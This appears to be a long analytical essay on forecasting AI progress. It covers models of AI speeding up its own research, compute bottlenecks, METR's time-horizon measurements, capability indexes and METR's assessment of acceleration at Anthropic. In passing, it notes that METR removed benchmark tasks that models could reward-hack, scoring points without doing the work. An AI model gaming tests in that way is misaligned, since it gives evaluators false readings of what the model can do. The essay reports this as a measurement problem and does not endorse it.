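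Ramez Naam, a technology writer, is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he writes that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. If this is read as an estimate of $k$, then $k$ is 0.1 to 0.2 and the long-run speed-up is only 11 to 25%. This is hard to reconcile with METR's later finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. Keeping Naam's estimate requires arguing that METR overstated the acceleration or misjudged its cause.

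### Whether experiment compute is a bottleneck

The threefold cut in Ho and Whitfill's estimates comes from how they model compute. Their baseline is a Cobb-Douglas function, in which more labour can always make up for scarce compute, though in ever larger amounts. Some people think even this overstates how well labour can replace compute, because researchers have to test ideas by training models, and extra researchers can't replace the chips needed to run those experiments.

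Economists represent different degrees of substitution by replacing the product $L^a C^{1-a}$ with

$$\left[aL^{\rho} + (1-a)C^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

As $\rho$ approaches 0, this becomes the Cobb-Douglas function. When $\rho$ is negative, labour and compute are harder to substitute, and adding labour alone speeds up research only up to a limit. The table shows how much faster research becomes when labour grows and compute stays fixed, with $a = ½$ and before ideas get harder to find.

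| Value of ρ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 | 10 | unlimited |
| −0.15 | 2.9 | 6.8 | about 100 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The AI Futures Project's median estimate is −0.15. According to METR's Thomas Kwa, Eli Lifland chose a value below zero because the Cobb-Douglas function implies infinitely fast progress when compute is infinite and the number of researchers stays the same. Kwa finds that less absurd than Lifland does. He thinks developers with unlimited compute might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, a speed-up of 100 to 1,000 times.

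At a tenfold increase in labour, the first two rows of the table are almost the same, so they are hard to tell apart using present-day data. Their predictions differ greatly once AI supplies hundreds of times today's labour. With Cobb-Douglas, a loop above the threshold keeps accelerating indefinitely. With any negative $\rho$, a given amount of compute caps research speed, and harder ideas eventually slow the loop down, though at −0.15 the slowdown could come after an enormous amount of progress.

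History gives some reason to doubt a severe compute bottleneck. Since 2012, when the image-recognition system AlexNet set off the deep learning boom, the compute available for experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude, and research labour by only three or four. If compute and labour could barely substitute for each other, and both had mattered in 2012, labour would now be much the scarcer of the two and AI labour would be extremely valuable. Compute could be the main constraint today only if it had been so scarce in 2012 that hiring more researchers would have achieved almost nothing.

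That argument assumes that a unit of compute yields as much knowledge now as it did then. If useful experiments have to be a certain fraction of the size of the largest models, the compute they need has grown along with the supply of chips, and compute may be as scarce as ever. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Henry Josephson's summary of his team's research at the University of Chicago, supports this view. It says that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale are the ones that need the most compute to find and validate.

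By contrast, METR found no evidence in its investigation at Anthropic of a significant bottleneck in compute, data or algorithms over the next 12 months, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. However, METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and Anthropic redacted the analysis.

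Ho and Whitfill propose settling the question by experiment, for example by randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing what they discover. Testing whether ideas found in small training runs still work in large ones would also help, but only a few companies could afford to do this at the largest scales.

### How much faster researchers must work to double progress

On November 6, 2026, the day after METR published its report on Anthropic, Ajeya Cotra used the doubling in the pace of overall progress to infer the effect AI must be having on researchers. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) starts from the fact that the growth rates of training compute and software add up to that of effective compute. If software used to supply a fraction $s$ of overall progress and training compute keeps growing at its old pace, software progress must become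 $1 + 1/s$ times as fast to double the total. That is 3 times if software supplied half of the old progress and 2.5 times if it supplied two thirds.

Cotra gives 2.5 to 3 as a reasonable range, then widens it to 2 to 3 because the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. METR was confident that faster scaling of training compute had not caused the acceleration, which gives some support to the assumption about training compute. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the share of algorithmic progress at perhaps 60 to 80%, which would give a range of 2.25 to 2.7.

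She then converts the speed-up in software progress into a labour uplift, assuming a Cobb-Douglas function in which labour and experiment compute are about equally important, so $a$ is ½. If AI adds labour and leaves the growth of experiment compute unchanged, the required labour uplift is the square of the speed-up in software progress, or 4 to 9 times.

The result depends heavily on that exponent. In a METR note on Anthropic's researchers, Kwa (2026) uses a rule from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that gives labour an exponent of 0.55. The table compares this value with Cotra's assumption and with the one third implied by Ho and Whitfill's figures.

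| Labour exponent | Uplift needed if software progress is 2 times as fast | 2.5 times as fast | 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 (Greenblatt) | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.33 (Ho and Whitfill) | 8 | 16 | 27 |

Part of the difference comes from how labour is defined. Ho and Whitfill count staff, and ten times as many staff get much less than ten times as much done. Greenblatt's exponent applies to making each researcher faster. Cotra also has faster researchers in mind. She asks readers to imagine that researchers live through ten days for every day that passes outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have matched this by hiring any number of people.

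The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so a constant labour uplift can't sustain it. In the growth model, holding software progress at $m$ times its old rate for $t$ years requires an uplift of

$$u(t) = \left(m\,e^{(m-1)Mt}\right)^{1/a}, \qquad M = an+(1-a)c$$

With $a = ½$ and Ho and Whitfill's growth rates for OpenAI, doubling the pace of software progress requires an uplift of 4 at first, about 12 after six months and 34 after a year. Tripling it requires 9 at first and almost 80 after six months. Cotra estimates that the uplift at Anthropic now has to be about 10, though she calls this very uncertain. Her estimate fits the lower end of her range for software progress much better than the upper end, and it is close to the roughly 12 that Anthropic staff informally reported.

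The formula also shows why rising uplift is poor evidence that progress is still accelerating. When software progress is twice as fast as before, uplift has to grow almost ninefold every year just to maintain that pace.

Cotra then considers what happens if the acceleration compounds. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". This extrapolation assumes that the acceleration keeps compounding, which is disputed. In the growth model, it compounds without limit only if $k$ exceeds 1. A software speed-up of two to three times requires a $k$ of only ½ to ⅔ if the speed-up has already levelled off, and somewhat more if it is still building up.

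Suppose software progress at Anthropic is now 2.5 times as fast as before. By a rough calculation from Ho and Whitfill's figures, $S$ would then reach infinity within a year only if each further doubling of $S$ made researchers about five times as fast. The median employee in an Anthropic survey in March 2026 reported an uplift of 4, and informal reports in the autumn gave 12. At the assumed rate, $S$ doubled a little more than twice in between, so each doubling made researchers about 1.6 times as fast. The two sets of reports may not be comparable, and superintelligence requires less than an infinite $S$. The effect of each doubling could also grow as AI takes over the tasks that still hold people up. Even so, a year looks too short unless the loop becomes much stronger than these reports suggest.

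The economist Robin Hanson notes in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* that some people interpret the doubling as a one-time jump, or as the result of companies optimising for benchmarks or moving training compute towards reinforcement learning. If they are right, the inferred labour uplift is too high. The estimate also depends on the size of the acceleration. METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration factor were 1.3. In that case, if software supplied half to two thirds of progress before the acceleration, Cotra's method gives an initial uplift of only 2.1 to 2.6.

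### Forecasts without a runaway loop

Kwa's simpler model of February 2026, with its median date of 2032 for 99% automation of AI research, has eight parameters, against 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. He treats research as a collection of tasks that can't substitute for one another. When AI can do a fraction $q$ of them, people concentrate on the rest, so human labour goes $1/(1-q)$ times as far. Automating half the work doubles the effective labour, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. Software then grows according to

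$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-q}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}\,S^{1-\beta}$$

and $q$ follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of effective compute. A parameter $v$ sets how steep that curve is. Going from 50% to 73% automation takes an increase in effective compute of between 4.5 and 67 times, depending on $v$.

Kwa got most of the parameter ranges from other models and from asking colleagues. In the model, AI could do 25 to 50% of the work in January 2026, when software efficiency was growing fivefold a year. Human labour doubles every year until 2029, then grows by 10% a year. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. In most of METR's simulations, research output by 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times as high, and software is at least a thousand times as efficient.

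None of this comes from runaway growth, because Kwa's parameter ranges rule it out. As $q$ approaches 1, the labour multiplier $1/(1-q)$ becomes proportional to effective compute raised to the power $v$. So $v$ has the same role as $f$, and growth runs away only if $\alpha v$ exceeds $\beta$. The largest $\alpha v$ in Kwa's ranges is 0.23 and the smallest $\beta$ is 0.3. To be conservative, he also assumes that AI never automates quite all of the work. Automation arrives in the early 2030s mainly because compute and software were already improving quickly.

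The date depends most on how fast ideas get harder to find and how much more effective compute each further step in automation takes. It moves beyond 2036 only if both values are pessimistic. The relative importance of labour and compute makes little difference, because both grow quickly. Kwa notes that he couldn't test the model on the past, since AI automated very little research before 2025.

A slowdown in compute would matter much more if labour contributed little to progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume, as an extreme case, that software progress depends only on experiment compute. This amounts to setting $a$ to 0, so AI labour can't speed up progress and a runaway loop is impossible by assumption. Given that time horizons and OpenAI's research compute had both grown exponentially, the model implies that horizon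 growth is proportional to compute growth, so halving compute growth would halve horizon growth.

To check part of this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the training method stays nearly the same. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose with training compute in a roughly straight line, and ten times the compute gave about 2.8 times the horizon. The trend levelled off somewhat at the top, but less so after they corrected for inefficient training. They don't consider two families of models decisive evidence.

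They then applied the rule to OpenAI's projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI would then reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the simple trend implies. At 80% reliability, it would reach the same horizon seven years later than the trend implies. If the levelling off is real, the delays would be longer, with a one-week horizon at 50% reliability arriving seven years late instead of two.

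Adding human labour to the model changes the result little. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues estimate that halving compute growth would then reduce horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. They give labour a weight of 0.67, but Ho and Whitfill had estimated 0.67 as the weight of compute. Swapping the weights would bring the reduction closer to 50%.

AI labour is a larger omission, but it doesn't protect progress from a compute slowdown if the feedback loop is below the threshold. In the steady-state formula, feedback multiplies the contributions of human labour and compute by the same factor. With Ho and Whitfill's weights and growth rates, halving the growth rate of experiment compute therefore reduces long-run software growth by about 38% at any feedback strength below the threshold. Software progress could keep accelerating as compute growth slowed only if the loop were above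 the threshold.

The delays also depend on which milestones come before the compute slowdown. Whitfill and colleagues start from the seven-month trend, under which models are still well short of a one-month horizon in 2028. With a four-month doubling time, leading models would reach that horizon in the second half of 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. The slowdown would then delay only longer horizons and higher success rates.

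## What the time-horizon measurements show from 2019 to 2026

Published estimates of the doubling time from METR's data range from 89 to 210 days, or about three to seven months, depending on which models and tasks the fit includes. The table lists the estimates, with 95% confidence intervals where the source gives them.

| Estimate | Models released | Doubling time (days) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
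| Kwa and colleagues, March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 | 166–240 |
| Redwood Research, August 2025 | "historically" | 210 | |
| | 2024 | 185 | |
| | 2025 | 135 | |
| METR, January 2026, old tasks | 2019 to 2025 | 196 | 162–223 |
| | 2023 to 2025 | 165 | 129–211 |
| | 2024 to 2025 | 109 | |
| METR, January 2026, new tasks | 2019 to 2025 | 196 | |
| | 2023 to 2025 | 131 | 107–161 |
| | 2024 to 2025 | 89 | |

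### How the estimate came down

Kwa and colleagues had already seen signs of a four-month doubling time in 2024. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reexamined the data in August 2025, after the release of GPT-5, and saw only a slight speed-up in 2024 and a clearer one in 2025. He dated models by their public release, which put OpenAI's o3 in 2025, although the company had demonstrated it in December 2024. Each year has so few leading models that assigning one to the adjacent year changes the rate for both.

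In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a revised set of tasks with new estimates for 14 models. METR fitted the trend starting from 2019, 2023 and 2024, and each later start gave a shorter doubling time. In a note that month on the limits of its method, METR estimated that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months since the original paper, which works out to one doubling every 3.5 months.

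The doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days could reflect either a continuing decline or a single change of pace in 2024, because the three windows overlap and end with the same models. Progress in 2023 was also unusually slow. On the new tasks, the GPT-4 of March 2023 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes, the version from that November 3.6 minutes, and GPT-4o, from May 2024, about five minutes, which is half a doubling in 14 months. A fit that starts in 2023 includes this flat stretch, while one that starts in 2024 mostly leaves it out. The horizon doubled about every 151 days from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, but about every 93 days from GPT-4o to the same model.

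Comparing the seven-month doubling time with the four-month one also mixes a change of period with a change of tasks. On the old tasks, dropping the models from before 2023 lowers the doubling time from 196 days to 165, and switching to the new tasks lowers it further, to 131. So roughly half of the fall comes from the change of tasks and would have appeared even if AI progress had been steady since 2023. The old tasks alone also give a doubling time below four months, 109 days, when the data start in 2024, but METR published no confidence interval for that period.

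### Why the revised tasks give a faster trend

METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which took the suite from 170 tasks to 228. All the new tasks come from HCAST and passed METR's quality checks only after the original paper. Most of the removals and revisions dealt with confusing descriptions, scoring errors, or tasks that were easy to reward-hack, meaning a model could get the points without doing the work. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

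On the new suite, older models score lower and recent ones higher, which makes the trend line steeper. The time-horizon estimates for the two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. The revision adds about 0.8 of a doubling to the measured growth between the first GPT-4, from 2023, and Opus 4.5, and four-fifths of this comes from GPT-4's lower estimate.

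METR also switched its testing software at the same time, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute develops. This switch had much less effect. When METR ran three models on the new tasks under both systems, each model's horizon differed by only a few minutes between the two.

METR says that the old and new growth rates aren't directly comparable over the whole period, because it didn't run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, which would have required substantial changes to the models' scaffolds. The new doubling time of 196 days therefore uses the old estimates for all three models, so its agreement with the old trend is only weak evidence about the new tasks. METR has data from both suites from 2023 onwards, but the sets of models only partly overlap.

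METR concludes that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty than the old ones, and so track a slightly different trend. The new doubling time of 131 days is just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days, but that interval describes how much the estimate would vary with an entirely fresh set of tasks. Because 155 of the 228 tasks in the new suite were already in the old one, the two estimates should agree more closely than the interval implies. METR considers the new tasks an improvement, and I see no strong reason to prefer the old ones, but the choice of suite changes the estimated doubling time by about a month.

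### Scores near the top of the scale

Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR first estimated about 14.5 hours, then corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April, has a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR reported a minimum because its measurements are unreliable above 16 hours.

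Lee concluded from the wide interval for Opus 4.6, 5 to 66 hours, that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact. A single score is weak evidence about the doubling time. GPT-5, released six months before Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about three hours. By February, that would have grown to 5.4 hours if it doubled every seven months, as in the old trend, to 8.5 hours if it doubled every four months, and to 12.4 hours if it doubled every 89 days. All three fall inside the interval, though the first only just does. This comparison slightly overstates the uncertainty, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, which makes the error in the ratio between two models smaller than their separate intervals imply. Even so, in its note on the limits of the measurements, METR advises against caring whether one model is 10% or 20%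 ahead of another.

The lengths of the longest tasks are uncertain. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the other 26. Across the whole suite, Fithian puts the share of tasks without valid human times at 29%, so only about a fifth of the shorter tasks lack them. The newest models' scores therefore depend the most on estimated task lengths.

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis barely changed the doubling time, but it changed the horizons themselves more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people moved them by a factor of 2.3. An error confined to the long tasks would be more serious. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that METR could be misjudging the acceleration in 2025 if the guesses for those tasks are consistently too high or too low.

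An error in the guesses matters more over a shorter period. Suppose they are twice what they should be, so that the true horizon of Opus 4.6 is six hours instead of 12, while the scores of earlier models are right. The average doubling time since GPT-4, which had a horizon of four minutes in March 2023, would rise from 4.7 months to 5.4. The average since GPT-5 would rise from three months to six. The measurements would still support a doubling time shorter than seven months, but not a further acceleration in 2026.

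Better measurements would be expensive. Lee reports that METR pays its programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000 or more. Four attempts at each of ten such tasks, about the number METR usually collects, would cost at least $320,000. Also, few experienced programmers can leave their jobs for a month to take a test.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argues that Mythos Preview exceeded the chart's range only at a 50% success rate, and that the same tasks leave plenty of room to measure it at 80% or 95%. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon at four hours, which is well within range. But METR derives the 50% and 80% horizons from the same two-parameter curve, so the shortage of hard tasks affects the 80% figure too, and better results on very long tasks can even lower it. Measuring a 99% horizon properly would take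 about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, with almost no faulty ones.

METR's newest results came out on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research, and its full title adds that these abilities are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that the update includes tasks METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. This is evidence against a stall in 2026, but the results depend more on estimated human times as the tasks get longer.

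### Could the data reveal a shrinking doubling time?

If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows 8-fold in 12 months and 64-fold in 24. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, it grows 10.4-fold in 12 months and 415-fold in 24. The second path is therefore only 1.3 times higher than the first after 12 months, but 6.5 times higher after 24.

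METR's intervals have historically extended about a factor of two in each direction, so a gap of a factor of 1.3 can't be detected from any one model's score. The interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, a factor of 6.5, which is as large as the gap that opens after two years. The interval for Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 13.

In practice, it is even harder to tell a shrinking doubling time from a constant one, because nobody knows that the doubling time started at four months. An analyst who sees only the scores can fit whatever constant doubling time matches them best. Over 12 months, a constant doubling time of 3.5 months reaches the same end point as the shrinking path and never differs from it by more than about 11%. Over 24 months, a constant doubling time that matches the shrinking path at both ends differs from it by at most a factor of two.

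The models released since GPT-4o allow a rough test on real data. Every path in the table starts in May 2024 at GPT-4o's time horizon of five minutes. The scores up to Opus 4.5 are the ones METR published in January 2026, before its March correction.

| Model | Constant, 4 months | Constant, 3 months | 4 months, shrinking 10% per doubling | METR's estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 26 min | 44 min | 29 min | 60 min (32–106) |
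| o3, April 2025 | 34 min | 65 min | 42 min | 121 min (74–201) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 1.1 h | 2.6 h | 1.8 h | 3.6 h (2.0–8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2.0 h | 5.8 h | 4.8 h | 5.3 h (2.8–12) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3.1 h | 10.2 h | 10.4 h | 12 h (5–66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 4.3 h | 16 h | 21 h | at least 16 h (8.5–55) |

A constant doubling time of three months and one that starts at four months and shrinks predict almost the same time horizon for Opus 4.6, so the first and last measurements alone don't favor either. The models in between fit the constant doubling time somewhat better, because superexponential growth would have sped up over the period, whereas the measured horizons jumped early in 2025 and then grew more slowly until the end of the year. The horizon doubled about every 80 days from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and about every 113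 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5.

This is weak evidence. If the true horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 32 minutes, the bottom of its interval, those figures become 107 and 82 days, which is a speed-up instead of a slowdown. If GPT-4o's was ten minutes, the top of its interval, both of the faster paths pass through every interval in the table, and the plain four-month path misses only o3's. The data since 2024 clearly favour a doubling time well below seven months, but they can't show whether it is still falling.

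METR's comparison of an exponential with a hyperbola stops in March 2025, so it can't settle whether progress is faster than exponential. METR rejects an S-shaped logistic curve for the trend because its early part looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data produce very different ceilings. Curves that grow faster than an exponential have the same problem. The early part of a hyperbola, for example, is also close to an exponential, and small errors in the scores can move the date at which it reaches infinity by years.

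Longer tasks would help only if their difficulty for AI rose in proportion to their length. Fithian sees no reason to assume that it does beyond the current range of task lengths, since the relation between how long a task takes humans and how hard it is for AI could flatten or steepen again. If 50-hour and 500-hour tasks were about equally hard for AI, horizons would rise sharply with no change in the pace of AI progress, and the chart would look superexponential.

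The flat stretch that Fithian found between two and 30 minutes seems to have distorted the published trend less than one might expect. When the analysis plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into human time, the result was almost identical to METR's original chart after rescaling. METR's method assumes an even rise in difficulty, which smooths over the flat stretch. The similarity between the charts makes it less likely that the faster growth since 2024 in METR's own figures is an artifact of the scale.

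### Reinforcement learning as a temporary boost

The main alternative to the explanation that AI is speeding up its own development is that reinforcement learning gave progress a temporary boost, which will fade once reinforcement learning takes up most of the training compute. A company that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold with little effect on its total. Another tenfold increase would take as much compute as the company now uses for all its training.

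Greenblatt suggested something similar in August 2025. He thought the data were consistent with a one-time bump from o3 followed by a return towards the historical rate, and he expected a doubling time of about 170 days over the next two years. In early 2026, after METR's revision, other proponents of the explanation predicted a slowdown that year and a full return to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026 or in 2027.

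Even a temporary speedup would leave AI permanently ahead of the old trend. If the doubling time were 3.5 months instead of seven for two years, horizons would double 6.9 times instead of 3.4. They would end up about 11 times as long, and every later milestone would arrive two years earlier. If the horizon was 16 hours in April 2026 and the doubling time returned immediately to seven months, AI would reach a one-month horizon in spring 2028, more than a year before the old trend's date of mid-2029. If the doubling time instead held at four months, AI would get there around May 2027.

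The measurements don't show the slowdown so far. At 170 days per doubling, GPT-5's three-hour horizon would have grown to about eight hours by April 2026, just below the bottom of the interval for Mythos Preview. By the central estimates, the horizon doubled about every 100 days over those months. Greenblatt had given a roughly one-in-four chance that AI would reach one-month tasks at 80% reliability by the start of 2028, which he calculated would require a doubling every 96 days on average.

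The original tasks can't show whether doubling times returned to seven months after April 2026, because measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on them. The other evidence points against such a return. METR's November update found that exponential growth continued on some capabilities, and The Indian Express reports that METR's investigation at Anthropic found that progress there had sped up.

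The forecast of a slowdown in 2026 therefore looks wrong, though it's too early to judge the one for 2027. Reinforcement learning may still have caused the original speed-up. Developers may have had more room to scale it up than the sceptics thought, or something else may have kept progress fast as its gains faded. AI's own contribution to research is an obvious candidate, but a chart of horizons against release dates would look the same in either case.

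### Other domains and tasks that need judgement

METR has applied its method outside software and found similar exponential trends, though the length of the horizons varies widely. Horizons in mathematics are close to those in software. For visual computer use, where a model works from what is on a screen, they are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive images poorly. In a note on the method's limits, METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, compared with about two hours on software tasks.

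If growth rates are similar, such gaps amount to delays. A factor of 40 to 100 is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so visual computer use would trail software by about two years if the doubling time is four months, and by three to four years if it is seven months. A forecaster who cares about jobs with a lot of screen work needs to account for this lag when using METR's headline horizon.

In some domains a time horizon has little meaning, because the time a task takes people hardly predicts whether AI will succeed. METR found this for questions about videos, and Fithian cites later work that found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. This can happen even within software. On SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of paid freelance jobs, how often a model succeeds doesn't correlate with the price of the job, which ought to reflect the hours it takes. Kwa, writing for METR, says he still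 doesn't know why.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the problem extends to the core of the benchmark, because the tasks are contrived and the human testers are a small, biased sample of METR's peers. Biased testers would mostly shift the level of the trend, but contrived tasks could also affect its slope. A program scores every task, and developers can use reinforcement learning to train models on anything a program can score. If that training became more effective from 2024, horizons on METR's tasks would have grown faster than AI's ability to do work that no program can score.

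In one exercise in METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the move towards more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

Choosing research directions and designing good tests are a large part of AI research, and it can take months to find out whether a choice was right. A 16-hour horizon on software tasks is evidence of how much of the coding AI could take over. But nobody has published a comparable series for research judgement, so its doubling time, if it has one, is unknown.

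## Capability indexes and METR's assessment inside Anthropic

Capability indexes track AI progress by combining a model's scores on many benchmarks into a single number. They don't use human working time as their scale, and they stay useful after models have solved nearly all of any one benchmark. Anthropic keeps its own index, which METR used in the autumn of 2026 to judge how fast the company's models were improving.

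### How an index puts many benchmarks on one scale

Epoch AI builds the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, from 41 benchmarks. A model doesn't need to take all of them. If some models have taken both an old benchmark and a newer one, their scores show how much harder the newer one is, so Epoch can compare models that never took the same benchmark.

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different exams. Each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The model's expected score is

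$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that METR uses for time horizons. Epoch AI estimates all these values together from the known scores. The slope controls how quickly a benchmark goes from hard to easy, so models soon saturate a benchmark with a steep slope.

A straight line on this scale means that a model's odds of success grow by the same factor every year. Suppose $C$ rises by 15 points a year and a benchmark has a slope of 0.1. The odds grow about 4.5-fold each year, and over three years the score goes from 18% to 50%, 82% and 95%. The raw score rises less in the last year, although capability grows at the same rate.

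In METR's formula, the logarithm of the time horizon replaces $C$, so linear growth in ECI should correspond to exponential growth in horizons, and so far it roughly has. Between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ECI rose by 13.3 points while the horizon doubled 3.6 times, or 3.7 points per doubling. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, it rose by 8.3 points while the horizon doubled 2.4 times, or 3.5 points per doubling. Superexponential growth in horizons would therefore appear on ECI as a line that keeps getting steeper, unless it came only from measuring horizons in human time.

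The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the scale is anchored by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Different anchors would change the number of points gained per year but not the ratio between two growth rates, which is used to detect an acceleration.

The spacing between scores is a more serious problem. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares ECI to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. ECI's statistical model determines which steps count as equal, and if it stretches the top of the scale, steady progress will look like acceleration. The same essay suggests that ECI and time horizons may share a measurement artefact, because the benchmarks are not independent of the models they measure. If they do, agreement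 between the two would be weaker confirmation than it seems.

### The break in 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with growth speeding up by 90% in April 2024. It found that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by only 40%, in October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months. Both dates roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and the growing use of reinforcement learning.

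The scores for individual models show how slow the earlier period was. OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 125.8, and GPT-4o, released 14 months later, scores 128.3. GPT-5, released 15 months after that, scores 150. Time horizons also barely grew during the lull, so part of the break in 2024 is the lull ending. The exact size of the lull is uncertain because the older scores are rough, with an interval for GPT-4 that runs from 115 to 133.

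Like the speed-up in time horizons, this break came too early for automated AI research to be a likely cause. The rate of frontier progress can therefore nearly double with almost no help from AI, so a later doubling at one company is, on its own, weaker evidence of automation.

### Anthropic's index and the jump at Mythos

Anthropic's version of the index, AECI, covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, hugobowne's summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A system card is a developer's account of a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic combines its own results with Epoch's public data, but few scores connect the two sets, so AECI scores aren't directly comparable with public ECI scores.

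To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits a line with one breakpoint and divides the slope after it by the slope before it. In spring 2026, this ratio depended heavily on the breakpoint's position. In one fit, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. In another, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28.

Much of the difference between the two fits came from a single model, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic later put about 5.8 points above the line through its earlier leading models. A fit rising 28.8 points a year takes about five months to get that far above the earlier line, while one rising 67.4 points a year takes about six weeks. Both fits describe roughly the same jump but spread it over different lengths of time.

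One possible explanation was a bigger training run. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* guessed that Mythos Preview took about $10^{27}$ operations to train, roughly on the industry's long-term trend. The run could still have been above trend for Anthropic, since leaks described a new tier of models larger than the company's Opus line. In that case, later models might fall back to a slower pace. The essay also suggested that Anthropic may optimise more for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its own index relative to Epoch's.

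Claude Opus 4.7, released after Mythos Preview, scored only about one point above the old trend line. This is consistent with Mythos Preview's jump coming from its size, but it is weak evidence against acceleration. Opus 4.7 was not Anthropic's most capable model, so its score is a poor measure of how fast the company's best models were improving.

The following six months count against the steeper fit, which greatly exaggerated the lasting rate because it was fitted to one sudden jump. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), which redraws METR's graph, puts the slope of METR's later trend line for Anthropic at about 29 points a year, almost exactly the slope from the fit that gave 1.86. At 67.4 points a year, Anthropic would have gained about 34 points from April to October instead of about 15.

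### What METR measured

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. Their work was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

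METR's access included benchmark scores for internal models, training compute, headcount, measures of algorithmic efficiency, spending on AI agents and staff surveys, according to a summary quoted by Zvi. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive, and it had the right to redact anything non-public from the published version.

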